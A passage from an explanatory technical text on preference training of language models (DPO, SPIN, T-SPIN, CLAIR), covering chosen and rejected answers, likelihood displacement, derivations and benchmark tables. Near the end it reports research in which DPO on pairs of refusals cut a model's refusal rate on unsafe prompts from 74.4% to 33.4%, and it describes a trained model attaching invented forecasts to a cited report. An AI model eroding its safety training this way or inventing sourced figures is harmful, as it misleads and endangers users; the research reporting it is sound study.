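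Dilution may also have weakened the effect of NADA's preference pairs, but it alone can't explain why they had less effect than the curated SFT examples. The pairs made up less than 3% of the preference data, enough to fill about 84 of the roughly 3,050 batches in the DPO stage. The SFT examples were a far smaller share of their own stage, enough for about 22 batches out of more than 23,000, yet they had a large effect. The learning rate, which sets how far each batch moves the model, was also 15 times lower at its peak in the DPO stage. The two methods use learning rates differently, so the ratio doesn't translate directly into a smaller effect, but the settings limited how much a small set of pairs could change a model that had already learned the scholars' style.

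The rest of the preference data may also have overlapped with NADA's pairs, leaving them less to add. For the *Fanar 2.0* pipeline, Abbas and colleagues analysed answers that users had flagged and used them to write prompt templates on religious traditions, family values and similar subjects. They then generated pairs of answers for DPO, one culturally suitable and one deliberately unsuitable, partly with models that had no safety training. If the Baseline's preference data included these pairs, as its use of the published recipe suggests, all three models had already been trained to reject culturally unsuitable answers. However, the same developers had also put culturally aligned examples into their SFT data, and NADA's SFT examples still made a large difference.

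The rejected answers were also out of date. They came from other models, or from an earlier version of the one the experts wanted to improve. By the time DPO began, the model had been through SFT on the finished NADA examples, and it may have stopped making many of the mistakes in the logs. *Tulu 3* (2024), the paper on the open model of that name, reports that DPO worked better when some answers came from the model that was about to undergo it. The NADA team could have sampled answers from the model after SFT and asked the scholars to judge them, but this would have required a second round of expert time, which the team had used logs to avoid.

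In *Tulu 3*'s experiments, prompts that the model had not seen during SFT gave slightly better results than prompts it had seen, although the best mixture used both. A dataset of 383,000 pairs performed about as well as one with 64,000 pairs from the same prompts, so making more pairs per prompt helped little. NADA's pairs use only prompts from its own SFT data, with an average of 2.4 pairs per prompt. Given the *Tulu 3* results, NADA's 5,386 pairs may have helped little more than one pair for each of its 2,243 prompts would have.

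The three models can't show which of these explanations matters most, because none of them was trained on NADA's preference pairs without its SFT examples. If such a model had clearly beaten the Baseline, that would mean a model can learn the scholars' standards from the pairs alone, and that the pairs added little in SFT+DPO because the model had already learned the same thing from the SFT examples. If it had only matched the Baseline, the problem would be the pairs themselves or how the pipeline used them.

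## Controlled tests of which side of the pair matters

The NADA experiment couldn't show why its preference pairs added so little. One possible explanation was that DPO learns mainly from the chosen answers, which the model had already been trained on in SFT. Pan and colleagues studied that idea more generally. They derived the distribution of answers that DPO trains a model toward, then trained models on chat data while varying the quality of either the chosen or the rejected answers and holding the other fixed. The quality of the chosen answers mattered more in their main test. Later experiments suggest that the source of the rejected answers can still determine whether DPO helps at all.

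### The distribution DPO aims for

Let π<sub>w</sub>(y|x) be the probability that answer y appears as the chosen answer to prompt x, and π<sub>l</sub>(y|x) the probability that it appears as the rejected one. When an expert's answer always wins, π<sub>w</sub> describes how experts answer and π<sub>l</sub> how the rejected model does. If the two answers in a pair are drawn independently, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

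$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y|x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y|x)}{\pi_l(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$$

To see why, take a pair of answers, a and b, without knowing which was chosen. Let R(y) be the ratio π<sub>w</sub>/π<sub>l</sub>. The probability that a was chosen is R(a)/(R(a) + R(b)), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with log R as the reward. The DPO loss is lowest when the model's predicted label probabilities match these probabilities, so β log(π/π<sub>ref</sub>) must equal log R plus a constant. Solving for π gives the result. Pan and colleagues give a longer derivation and point out that the result doesn't require anyone's preferences to follow the Bradley–Terry model.

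DPO therefore rewards an answer for being typical of the chosen source and untypical of the rejected one. An answer's quality affects this reward only to the extent that it distinguishes the two sources. The assumption that the two answers are independent is reasonable when the expert writes without seeing the model's answer, but not when the expert edits the rejected draft, because the draft then determines much of the chosen text.

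If the rejected answers come from the reference model (π<sub>l</sub> = π<sub>ref</sub>) and β is 1, the reference probabilities cancel and the trained model is exactly π<sub>w</sub>, so it gives each answer as often as the experts do.

A prompt with three possible answers illustrates the effect of other values of β. The reference model gives the answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and experts give them with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, so the expert-to-reference ratios are 0.2, 0.75 and 6.

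| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Experts | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Trained model, β = 2 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Trained model, β = 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Trained model, β = 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Trained model, β = 0.1 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 1 |

At β = 0.1 the formula raises each ratio to the tenth power. Six to the tenth is about 60 million, while 0.75 to the tenth is about 0.06. The second answer, which experts give 30% of the time, ends up with a probability of about 4 in a billion.

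Practitioners often set β between 0.03 and 0.1, so the example is not extreme. At such values, the target of DPO is a model that nearly always gives the answer with the highest ratio. In the example, experts also give that answer most often, but this need not be so. If experts gave a fourth answer 3% of the time and the base model gave it 0.1% of the time, its ratio of 30 would be the highest. In the limit, a model trained on a dataset meant to show that experts legitimately differ would lose that variety, and it could favour a rare answer peculiar to experts over their usual one.

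Real training stops well short of this limit. Pan and colleagues trained with β = 0.1 but made only two passes over the data at a low learning rate. Real datasets also have far too few answers per prompt to estimate the ratios. The formula is therefore a better guide to the direction in which DPO pushes the model than to where a given run ends.

### Rejected answers sampled afresh at every step

Pan and colleagues also analysed an online version of DPO in which the chosen answers stay fixed, perhaps because people wrote them in advance, while the current model supplies new rejected answers throughout training. They proved that this method is approximately SFT on the chosen answers.

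The proof starts from the gradient, the direction in which a training step moves the parameters. Each pair contributes a weighted push towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. When β is small, the weight is close to one half for every pair. The pushes away from the rejected answers then cancel on average, because the model drew those answers from its own distribution and its probabilities have to sum to 1. What remains is

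$$\mathcal{L} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\left(\text{SFT loss on the chosen answers} + \frac{\beta}{2}\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\right)$$

where D<sub>KL</sub> measures how far the model has moved from the reference model.

The proof assumes that the rejected answers come from the model as it is at that step, that they are independent of the chosen answers, and that β times the margin is small enough for the logistic function to be nearly linear. The last assumption holds less well as training proceeds. In the pharmacist example, the logistic function's value had already fallen to 0.27.

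Resampling the rejected answers from the model as it trains greatly changes the result in the three-answer example. If the trained model replaces π<sub>l</sub> in the ratio formula, the solution is proportional to π<sub>w</sub><sup>1/(1+β)</sup> π<sub>ref</sub><sup>β/(1+β)</sup>. At β = 0.1, this gives probabilities of 0.12, 0.33 and 0.55, close to the experts' own. When the rejected answers were sampled once from the reference model, the same β put almost all the probability on the third answer. Fresh samples stop pushing the model once it answers like the experts, but old samples keep pushing it away from the reference model even when it no longer resembles that model. Self-play training, covered in the next section, falls between the two because it resamples once per round.

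### Answers that appear in no pair

Pan and colleagues also prove that if a good answer never appears in the data, as either a chosen or a rejected answer, a DPO step leaves its probability unchanged. They conclude that DPO can't promote good behaviour that the dataset lacks, however low the loss goes. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) builds on this with the more careful claim that when good chosen answers are rare, DPO gets little *direct* signal to make good answers more likely.

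The proof assumes that the log-ratio of each answer can move independently, as if the model were a table with a separate entry for every possible text. It also ignores the fact that probabilities sum to 1, which is enough to make the literal claim false. For example, training the reference model above on a single pair in which the third answer beats the first might raise the third answer's score by 1 and lower the first's by 1. The probabilities then become 0.21, 0.47 and 0.32, so the second answer rises from 40% to 47% although no pair contains it. A weaker claim does hold for the table model. The probabilities of all the absent answers rise or fall by the same factor, so training doesn't make the good ones more likely relative to the bad ones.

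Every answer a neural network gives depends on the same parameters, so DPO can teach it to produce texts unlike anything in the data. This happened in an experiment by Geng and colleagues on bold section headings. Every chosen answer had three sections and every rejected one had two. The model wrote 5.9 sections on average before training and 81 after DPO, turning nearly every word into a heading. SFT on the same three-section answers instead lowered the average from 5.9 to 4.4.

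Training depends on that kind of generalisation because users will ask questions that no dataset contains, but the loss doesn't guarantee that the model generalises in the right direction. As the pharmacist example showed, the loss can fall even when the chosen answer becomes less likely. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, examined where the lost probability goes. Suppose a model gives the chosen answer 40% of the time and the rejected one 10%. If training cuts these to 20% and 0.01%, the margin grows by about 6, which lowers the DPO loss. Meanwhile, the total probability of all other answers rises from 50% to about 80%, and the dataset has no labels showing which of those answers are good. Cho and colleagues confirmed experimentally that probability moves to answers outside the data. They propose limiting how much the loss can fall when the rejected answer becomes less likely.

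The theorem as stated is too strong for an expert dataset, because experts can influence answers to questions they never wrote about. But how the network generalises determines what that influence is.

### Five tiers of quality

Pan and colleagues started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had been through SFT as part of the Tülu 3 project. They took 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of chat prompts with answers from several models, and 4,603 from Open Assistant 2, removing any that the model had seen in SFT. They scored all the available answers to each prompt with the Skywork reward model and kept five, which they labelled best, high, medium, low and worst.

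One series of training sets always used the worst answer as the rejected one and varied the chosen answer. The other always used the best answer as the chosen one and varied the rejected answer. The table gives the UltraFeedback results, averaged over three runs. The AlpacaEval figures are again length-corrected win rates. MMLU tests general knowledge, IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, TruthfulQA tests resistance to common misconceptions, and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

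| Chosen / rejected | AlpacaEval | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| Low / worst | 25.8 | 61.4 | 76.5 | 56.1 | 79.3 |
| Medium / worst | 26.7 | 62.1 | 75.8 | 58.0 | 78.6 |
| High / worst | 30.9 | 63.7 | 77.0 | 61.3 | 79.5 |
| Best / worst | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |
| Best / low | 34.5 | 63.4 | 76.9 | 58.6 | 80.8 |
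| Best / medium | 34.2 | 63.3 | 76.7 | 59.4 | 80.2 |
| Best / high | 33.6 | 62.5 | 76.0 | 58.7 | 79.0 |
| Best / fresh samples (online DPO) | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |
| Best only (continued SFT) | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |

Improving the chosen answer from low to best raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. Changing the rejected answer from high to worst raised it only from 33.6% to 36.5%, although the rejected answer's average reward score changed more (5.3 points, compared with 4.0 for the chosen answer). Per point of reward, improving the chosen answer had about five times the effect. Chosen answers also had the larger effect in the Open Assistant results, where improving them raised the win rate from 15.2% to 20.9%, while varying the rejected answers moved it only between 19.2% and 20.9%.

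In the other UltraFeedback columns, the rejected answer's effect was two thirds as large as the chosen answer's on MMLU and slightly larger on IFEval and GSM8K. So the finding that chosen quality dominates rests mostly on AlpacaEval, where one language model grades chat answers by overall appeal, which is much the same quality a reward model had used to sort the training answers.

Online DPO performed similarly to continued SFT, as the theorem predicts. On AlpacaEval, online DPO scored 37.6% and SFT 35.8% with UltraFeedback, while the scores with Open Assistant were 19.0% and 18.7%. Online DPO scored higher in nine of the ten comparisons across both datasets, nearly always by less than a point. The SFT run used twice the learning rate, so a small gap in either direction means little.

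The best-over-worst result is harder to explain if only the chosen answers matter. That run used the same chosen answers as continued SFT but scored about 3 points higher on MMLU and IFEval and 5 points higher on TruthfulQA. Some of the gap may be due to damage from the higher SFT learning rate. But the model seems to have learned something from a fixed set of bad answers that it did not learn from imitation or from its own fresh samples.

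None of these experiments involved an expert. Pan and colleagues defend the reward model by comparing it with a language-model judge on 10,000 prompts where the two ranked the answers differently. Models trained on the reward model's selection did better, which supports using it to filter chat data. In a specialised field, however, the reward model may score an expert's terse, correct answer below a model's fluent, wrong one. The experiments don't show what happens when the best answer is the correct one and the reward model can't detect that it is correct.

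### How much better the chosen answer has to be

Improving the chosen answer also widens the gap between it and the rejected answer, so either the better answer or the wider gap could explain the gains. Pan and colleagues built six UltraFeedback training sets to separate these effects. Two of the sets reuse the chosen answers from another set and change only the rejected ones.

| Chosen answers' average reward | Average gap | AlpacaEval win rate |
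|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0% |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6% |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2% |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4% |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3% |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3% |

The win rates rank in the same order as the values in the first column. When the chosen answers were identical, widening the gap between chosen and rejected answers raised the win rate by 1.4 points in one case and 0.8 in the other. The paper also attributes gains of 3.0 to 4.6 points to the gap, based on comparisons that it describes as holding chosen quality constant. The chosen scores differ in those comparisons, so 0.8 to 1.4 points is the fair estimate of the gap's effect.

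Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, found a far larger effect. They sampled 200 answers per prompt from the model they were about to train, scored them with a reward model, and picked answers at seven positions in the distribution of scores, such as the mean or two standard deviations above it. They built a training set from each of the 21 pairings of a higher position with a lower one. When they kept the chosen answer at two standard deviations above the mean, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a win rate of 34.6% with the rejected answer one standard deviation above the mean and 48.2% with it two standard deviations below.

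The two results are compatible if the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers matters up to a certain size and little beyond it. According to the ratio formula, some gap is needed because DPO learns nothing when both answers come from the same distribution. Two above-average samples from one model may differ by little more than noise in the reward score, which would make many labels arbitrary. Geng and colleagues trained on 21 pairings of Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes, always preferring the larger model's answers. Benchmark averages rose with the quality gap until it reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Xiao and colleagues found that pairing the best of the 200 answers with the worst gave the lowest training loss but a win rate about 3 points below their best pairing, which they attributed to overfitting.

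Geng and colleagues disagree more seriously with the claim that the chosen answers set a ceiling. In one test they kept only the UltraFeedback answers from models weaker than Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, then trained the much stronger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on them. SFT on the chosen answers cut its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5. In their Qwen experiments, better chosen answers helped only until they matched the quality of the model being trained. The SFT theorem implies a ceiling only for online DPO. When the rejected answers are fixed, the model can extrapolate past the chosen ones, as it did with the bold headings. The choice of benchmarks probably also explains part of the disagreement. These averages rely heavily on questions with definite answers, where Pan and colleagues also found that the quality of the chosen answers mattered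 less.

Developers commonly discard pairs whose scores are close, and half the pairs in UltraFeedback differ by less than one point on its rating scale. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that DPO does worse on 5,000 close pairs than on 5,000 pairs with a wide margin. Its method, MixDPO, still uses the close pairs. It runs DPO on the clear pairs first, then SFT on the chosen answers from the 7,387 closest pairs. On Llama-3-8B, MixDPO raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate from 9.4% to 14.4%, but it did worse than plain DPO on Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts (16.6% against 20.4%). The gain also depended on defining "close" strictly. When about half the pairs went to SFT, the AlpacaEval win rate fell to 3.8%, roughly that of the starting model.

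This matters for expert data because when the model already handles a question well, an expert's answer will often be only slightly better than the model's. The expert's answer may still be worth imitating, even if the model learns little from the contrast. Current practice takes both views into account. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes using a judge model to score several samples per prompt and keeping a helpfulness pair only if the best answer scored above 6 and beat the worst by at least 2. Pairs were also dropped if one answer was more than one and a half times as long as the other.

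### The source of the rejected answers

Pan and colleagues mainly varied how bad the rejected answers were, but one of their experiments suggests that the source of those answers matters more. They replaced a tenth of the UltraFeedback pairs with pairs containing the best of eight answers sampled from the starting model. The AlpacaEval win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%, a bigger gain than varying the quality of the rejected answers from high to worst had produced. With weaker chosen answers, the same replacement raised the win rate only from about 26% to 27.7%. The interpretation is uncertain because their procedure allows a sampled answer to replace the chosen one if it scores higher, but they describe the chosen answers as unchanged.

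Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, isolated the effect of the rejected answer's source, using programming problems with automatic tests. They first trained Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes with SFT on correct GPT-4o solutions. They then ran DPO on 24,248 further problems, pairing another correct GPT-4o solution as the chosen answer with a rejected program that failed at least one test. Only the model that wrote the rejected program varied. The scores are the percentage of programs that passed when each trained model wrote four per problem.

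| Model trained | Continued SFT, no rejected answers | DPO, rejected answers from the model after SFT | DPO, rejected answers from the model before SFT | DPO, best smaller Qwen model as source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 56.3 | 52.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 |
| 14B | 60.9 | 58.2 | 59.6 | 62.6 |
| 32B | 64.5 | 63.1 | 63.9 | 65.5 |
| 72B | 65.0 | 65.1 | 65.9 | 67.5 |

Training the three smaller models to reject their own failures worked worse than training them with no rejected answers. At every size, failures from any smaller model worked better as rejected answers than the model's own. The difference was smaller when the trained model wrote its single most likely program instead of sampling, which means much of the apparent harm from rejecting its own failures comes from sampling. In that setting, the 14B model scored 63.3% with its own post-SFT failures and 64.4% with the best smaller source, both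 above continued SFT at 62.5%.

An almost correct answer may work poorly as the rejected answer in a pair. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to return the largest number in a list, and a program that returns the larger of that number and zero is wrong only when every number is negative. Lowering the probability of this program also lowers the probability of most of what a correct program needs. Consistent with this, Cai and colleagues found that rejected answers worked better when the reference model assigned them low probability. The result held when they chose among eight failures from the same small model, matched for length and share of tests passed. Training on the less probable failures gave 63.1%, and training on the more probable ones gave 61.9%.

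This goes against the usual argument for on-policy rejected answers, that a model should learn from its own mistakes. It does not contradict the SFT theorem, because Cai and colleagues sampled the failures only once. It is also compatible with the gain that Pan and colleagues saw in chat, where the model's own answers made up a tenth of the data and its strongest sample was used. It does make it less convincing to attribute the small gain from NADA's pairs to rejected answers from other or older models, since such answers were not a disadvantage here.

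Cai and colleagues also tested how closely a rejected answer needs to match its prompt. For the 14B model, gibberish of matching length gave 60.9%, no better than continued SFT. Failed programs written for other problems gave 62.0%, and failed programs for the right problem gave 62.6%. Shuffling the words of the mismatched programs into nonsense still gave 61.7%. About two thirds of the benefit therefore did not depend on the rejected program being an attempt at the same problem. For the 7B model, mismatched programs gave the full benefit. If the same held in medicine or law, much of the effort experts put into picking out a specific bad answer would add little to DPO, but nobody has run this control on expert-written pairs.

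## Human text the model finds improbable: self-play training and written refusals

In the programming tests above, rejected answers worked better when the model gave them a low probability, but a low probability is a problem for chosen answers. An expert who writes from scratch usually produces text that the base model would almost never generate, and DPO can then reduce its loss without making the model likely to answer as the expert did. Studies of self-play training, which repeatedly pairs human answers with the latest model's own, show how this happens and report detailed measurements, although a language model wrote their "human" answers. The Chinese video platform Bilibili met a related problem when it compared human-written refusals with refusals from its own model, but it published almost no measurements.

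### Self-play fine-tuning

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, started from a common situation. A team has a set of good answers, has already run SFT on them, and gains nothing from another pass. Their method, SPIN, turns the same answers into preference pairs without a judge or any new annotation:

1. Keep the human answers in the SFT dataset as the chosen answers throughout.
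2. Have the latest model answer every prompt, and mark its answers as rejected.
3. Train the model to prefer the human answers.
4. Make the newly trained model the opponent, which writes the next rejected answers, and return to step 2.

SPIN labels answers only by who wrote them, so training pushes the model away from its own answer even when that answer is better than the human one.

Let π<sub>t</sub> be the latest model, y the human answer and y′ the model's answer. The loss is

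$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIN}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y'|x)}{\pi_t(y'|x)}\right)\right], \qquad \ell(m) = \log(1 + e^{-m})$$

Since ℓ(m) equals −log σ(m), this is the DPO loss. The latest model generates the rejected answers and is also the reference model.

Training can't reduce the loss any further once the model's answers follow the same distribution as the human ones. Any pair of texts is then equally likely to appear with its labels in either order. A change to the model that gives the pair a scaled margin of 1 in one order gives it −1 in the other, and the two losses average 0.81, compared with 0.69 for an unchanged model. Because ℓ is convex, no change can bring the average below 0.69. If the distributions differ, some answers come from people more often than from the model, and making those answers more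 probable reduces the loss. Chen and colleagues prove both results, the second for a suitably chosen β.

They also show that one complete round would end at the ratio formula from the previous section, with the rejected answers drawn from the reference model. This formula suggests that the rounds may never reach the stopping point. Apart from a constant, each complete round multiplies the log of the human-to-model ratio by 1 − 1/β. With β at 1, the gap closes in one round, and with β at 5 it shrinks by a fifth. With β at 0.1, it grows ninefold and changes sign. In the three-answer example, one such round put nearly all the probability on the experts' favourite answer, and a second would move it to the answer they give least often. Chen and colleagues used 0.1 for every round except the last, which used 5. Each round made only two passes over the data at a low learning rate, which probably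 kept the model far from these extremes.

The SPIN experiments started with a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model that had already been through SFT on UltraChat200k, a public set of dialogues, and reused 50,000 prompts from that set. The first round, called iteration 0, raised the average over six benchmarks from 58.14% to 60.80%, a gain of 2.66 points. The next three rounds added 1.32, 0.85 and 0.19 points. Another epoch of SFT instead lowered the average to 57.23%, so the model learned something from the contrast with its own answers that it did not learn from further imitation. DPO on about 62,000 pairs with GPT-4's judgments took the same starting model to 61.31%, which SPIN passed in its second round.

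But OpenAI's models, not people, wrote the "human" answers in UltraChat, and the starting model had already trained on them, so the gap between chosen and rejected answers was probably smaller than it would be if experts had written the chosen answers.

One of the paper's examples suggests that the model learned the wording of the chosen answers before their substance. The prompt is a question about how economic growth in Horsham, an English town, compares with growth nearby, and the chosen answer includes a disclaimer about having no access to current data. After three rounds of training, the model opens with a similar disclaimer but then gives growth forecasts of 2.3% and 2.8%, which it attributes to a 2019 PwC report. The training rewards an opening that reliably distinguishes the chosen answers from the model's own, whether or not the rest of the answer is cautious.

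### Higher reward, lower likelihood

In *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) repeated the SPIN experiment and tracked likelihoods as well as rewards. An answer's reward in SPIN is β log(π<sub>θ</sub>/π<sub>t</sub>), which measures how much the current round has raised its probability. In the first round, the chosen answers were more probable than the generated ones. In the next two rounds, they had higher rewards but lower log-likelihoods than the generated answers. Nearly half of the samples showed this mismatch in the second round.

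An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose the chosen answer starts at a log-probability of −200 and the model's own answer at −120. Training raises the chosen answer to −190 and lowers the model's answer to −150. With β at 0.1, the rewards are +1 and −3, and the loss has dropped from 0.69 to about 0.02. The model's answer is still e<sup>40</sup> times as probable as the chosen one, so a user would almost never see the chosen one. Log-probability also falls with length, so a difference in length can widen or hide such a gap.

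Their replacement, T-SPIN, removes the reference model and adds a third answer, y<sub>0</sub>, from the model as it was before any self-play:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{T-SPIN}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y|x) - \alpha\log\pi_\theta(y'|x)\big) + \gamma\,\ell\big(\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y'|x) - \alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_0|x)\big)\Big]$$

Without a reference model, the first term is small only if the chosen answer is more probable than the generated one. When the model's answer becomes identical to the chosen answer, the SPIN loss is the same for every possible model and gives training no direction. The second term still provides a direction because it compares the latest answer with the original model's, which still differs. Wang and colleagues set α to 1 and γ to 0.1, except in the first round, when y′ and y<sub>0</sub> come from the same model and γ is 0.

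The table shows averages over ten benchmarks for the same Zephyr model, trained on 50,000 UltraChat answers.

| Method | Start | Iteration 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 38.56 | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
| T-SPIN without the third answer | 38.56 | 39.75 | 39.45 | 41.63 | 41.64 | 41.79 |
| T-SPIN | 38.56 | 39.75 | 42.56 | 42.79 | 43.23 | 43.47 |

After two rounds, T-SPIN reached 42.56%, compared with 40.65% for SFT on the same 50,000 answers and 42.01% for SFT on 200,000. Wang and colleagues conclude that T-SPIN can match SFT with a quarter of the annotated data, which would save money for anyone paying experts by the answer.

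Nearly all of T-SPIN's average gain in those two rounds came from two tests, GSM8K and IFEval, which account for 3.9 of the 4.0 points. Without IFEval, SFT on 200,000 answers is slightly ahead, at 44.5% to 44.3%, although T-SPIN leads on the other nine tests by iteration 4. The starting model also had unusual room to improve on IFEval, where it scored 2.76%. In the paper's example, it answered a request for a thank-you card with a list of ten questions about the organisation. On a second model, Mistral-7B, T-SPIN did not overtake SFT until iteration 3.

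The SFT baseline differs between the two papers. Chen and colleagues found that another epoch of SFT on UltraChat200k lowered the Zephyr model's GSM8K score from 26.8% to 25.9%. Wang and colleagues report that SFT on the same dataset raised it from 25.9% to 42.3%. Neither paper explains the difference, and until someone does, the saving in annotated answers is hard to quantify.

### How DPO can lower the chosen answer's probability

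A chosen answer can gain probability and still be less probable than the model's own, as in the example above. DPO can also make the chosen answer less probable than it was before training. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They produced it with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained the most probability.

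A language model scores each possible next word by multiplying a vector for the text so far by a vector for that word. A DPO step moves the text's vector along the difference between the chosen word's vector and the rejected word's. This raises the score of any word whose vector points the same way as that difference, whether or not the word resembles the chosen one.

In a made-up example with two dimensions, negation and emphasis, "No" is at (1, 0), "Never" at (1.2, 1) and "Yes" at (−1, 0). Training the model with DPO to prefer "No" to "Never" moves it in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is (−0.2, −1). One step lowers the score of "Never" by 1.24 and the score of "No" by 0.2, but raises the score of "Yes" by 0.2, because moving away from "Never" also means moving away from negation. If the model starts with 85% on "No", 14% on "Yes" and 1% on "Never", ten steps leave 10% on "No"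 and 90% on "Yes". The DPO loss still falls from 0.69 to 0.30, with β at 0.1, because the margin of "No" over "Never" grows by 10.4.

Razin and colleagues extend the analysis to full-length answers, assuming for simplicity that training can adjust each internal vector freely. They find that the chosen answer tends to lose more probability when the model's internal vectors for the two answers are similar. They built a similarity score from the sums of those vectors and used it to pick sets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback. Chosen answers always lost more probability in the sets with higher scores, whereas the number of edits separating two answers did not predict the loss. High-scoring pairs often had a rejected answer longer than the chosen one. A specialist's terse reply may therefore lose probability when paired with a model's long one, even if the two share few words. *DPO-Shift* (2025)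 also links the problem to similar pairs and reports that chosen answers lose probability on test data as well as in training.

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) give a different explanation in *3D-Properties*. When the rejected answer is a hundredth as probable as the chosen one, the DPO loss is a hundred times as sensitive to a small change in the rejected answer's probability as to the same change in the chosen answer's. They argue that training therefore comes to suppress the rejected answer and no longer controls the chosen answer's probability. In their toy model, with four prompts and ten possible answers, the chosen answers' probability rose at first, then fell as answers outside the dataset became more probable. But the loss is equally sensitive to both answers when changes are measured in log-probability. The imbalance can lower the chosen answer's probability only if the two answers'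 probabilities are linked in some way, and Yan and colleagues also rely on the two answers sharing words and patterns.

Likelihood displacement can undo safety training even when the answers are sampled from the model being trained. Razin and colleagues sampled two answers to each of a set of unsafe prompts from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, labelled refusals as better than compliance and broke ties with a reward model. Both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. DPO on these pairs nevertheless cut the model's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training on human-labelled pairs of answers from a range of other models caused no such drop, and neither did training on the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores.

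### Human-written refusals at Bilibili

Perplexity expresses how improbable a text is under a model, averaged over its n tokens:

$$\text{PPL}(y|x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\right)$$

If the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. If it gives three tokens a probability of 0.5 and a fourth 0.02, the perplexity is about 4.5, so a single unexpected token can more than double the perplexity of a short text. Because perplexity is an average over tokens, a long answer doesn't get a high perplexity merely for being long.

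In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use perplexity to explain their choice of refusals for training Index-1.9B-Chat, a small chat model from Bilibili. They tried two ways of making DPO pairs for unsafe requests. In the first, the chosen answer was a refusal from a human-written collection, and the rejected answer was the SFT model's response. In the second, the SFT model wrote the chosen refusal itself, guided by a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's message). They report that the human refusals had high perplexity under the SFT model, and that training towards them inflated the refusal rate and caused catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities the model already had. Training towards the model's own refusals taught it to decline unsafe requests without those side effects, so the team adopted the second method.

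Li and colleagues publish no perplexity for either kind of refusal, no refusal rates, no measure of forgetting and no count of the safety pairs. They report that the full DPO dataset has over 100,000 pairs and that DPO raised the model's average score from 2.295 to 2.318 out of 3 on an in-house test of more than 300 prompts. That test has no safety category, and the published results include no model trained on the human refusals.

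An appendix contains one example, a request for instructions on making a harmful computer virus. The human refusal apologises for being unable to answer for now and invites another question. The model's refusal explains what viruses do, notes that creating or spreading them is illegal and suggests ways to protect a computer. The two refusals therefore differ in content and length as well as probability. The human refusal would fit any question, so a model trained to produce it more often could easily start giving it to harmless questions. The model's refusal is harder to misapply because it is about viruses.

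That could explain the extra refusals even if perplexity had no effect. A fair test would require either human-written refusals specific to each request or stock refusals that the model has rephrased without adding content.

The scheme the team adopted pairs the SFT model's ordinary response with its prompted refusal, so it risks pairing two refusals when the model already refuses the request. Most of the pairs that made Llama refuse less contained two refusals. Li and colleagues do not mention removing such pairs.

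### Revising the model's own answer

Writing a polite refusal takes little expertise, so Bilibili lost little by replacing people's wording with the model's. The same replacement would lose more if an expert's answer contained something the model doesn't know. One compromise is to start from the model's answer and change only what needs changing. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) call their version of this CLAIR in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. They use the model's own answer as the rejected one and a lightly revised copy as the chosen one. They used GPT-4 Turbo for the revisions, though they note that Meta used human revisions in developing Llama 3.1.

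They compared CLAIR with other kinds of pairs on the same 32,000 prompts, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO and with their own loss, APO-zero. Unlike DPO, APO-zero treats the two answers' rewards separately, so it penalizes any fall in the chosen answer's probability. The table shows the gain in points on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers.

| Chosen answer / rejected answer | DPO, June 2024 version | APO-zero, June | DPO, August 2024 version | APO-zero, August |
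|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo's revision / model's draft (CLAIR) | +0.55 | +7.65 | +5.05 | +5.95 |
| Better / worse of two answers from the model | +4.00 | +4.65 | +5.20 | +5.35 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's fresh answer / model's answer | −5.00 | −1.70 | −3.10 | −4.85 |

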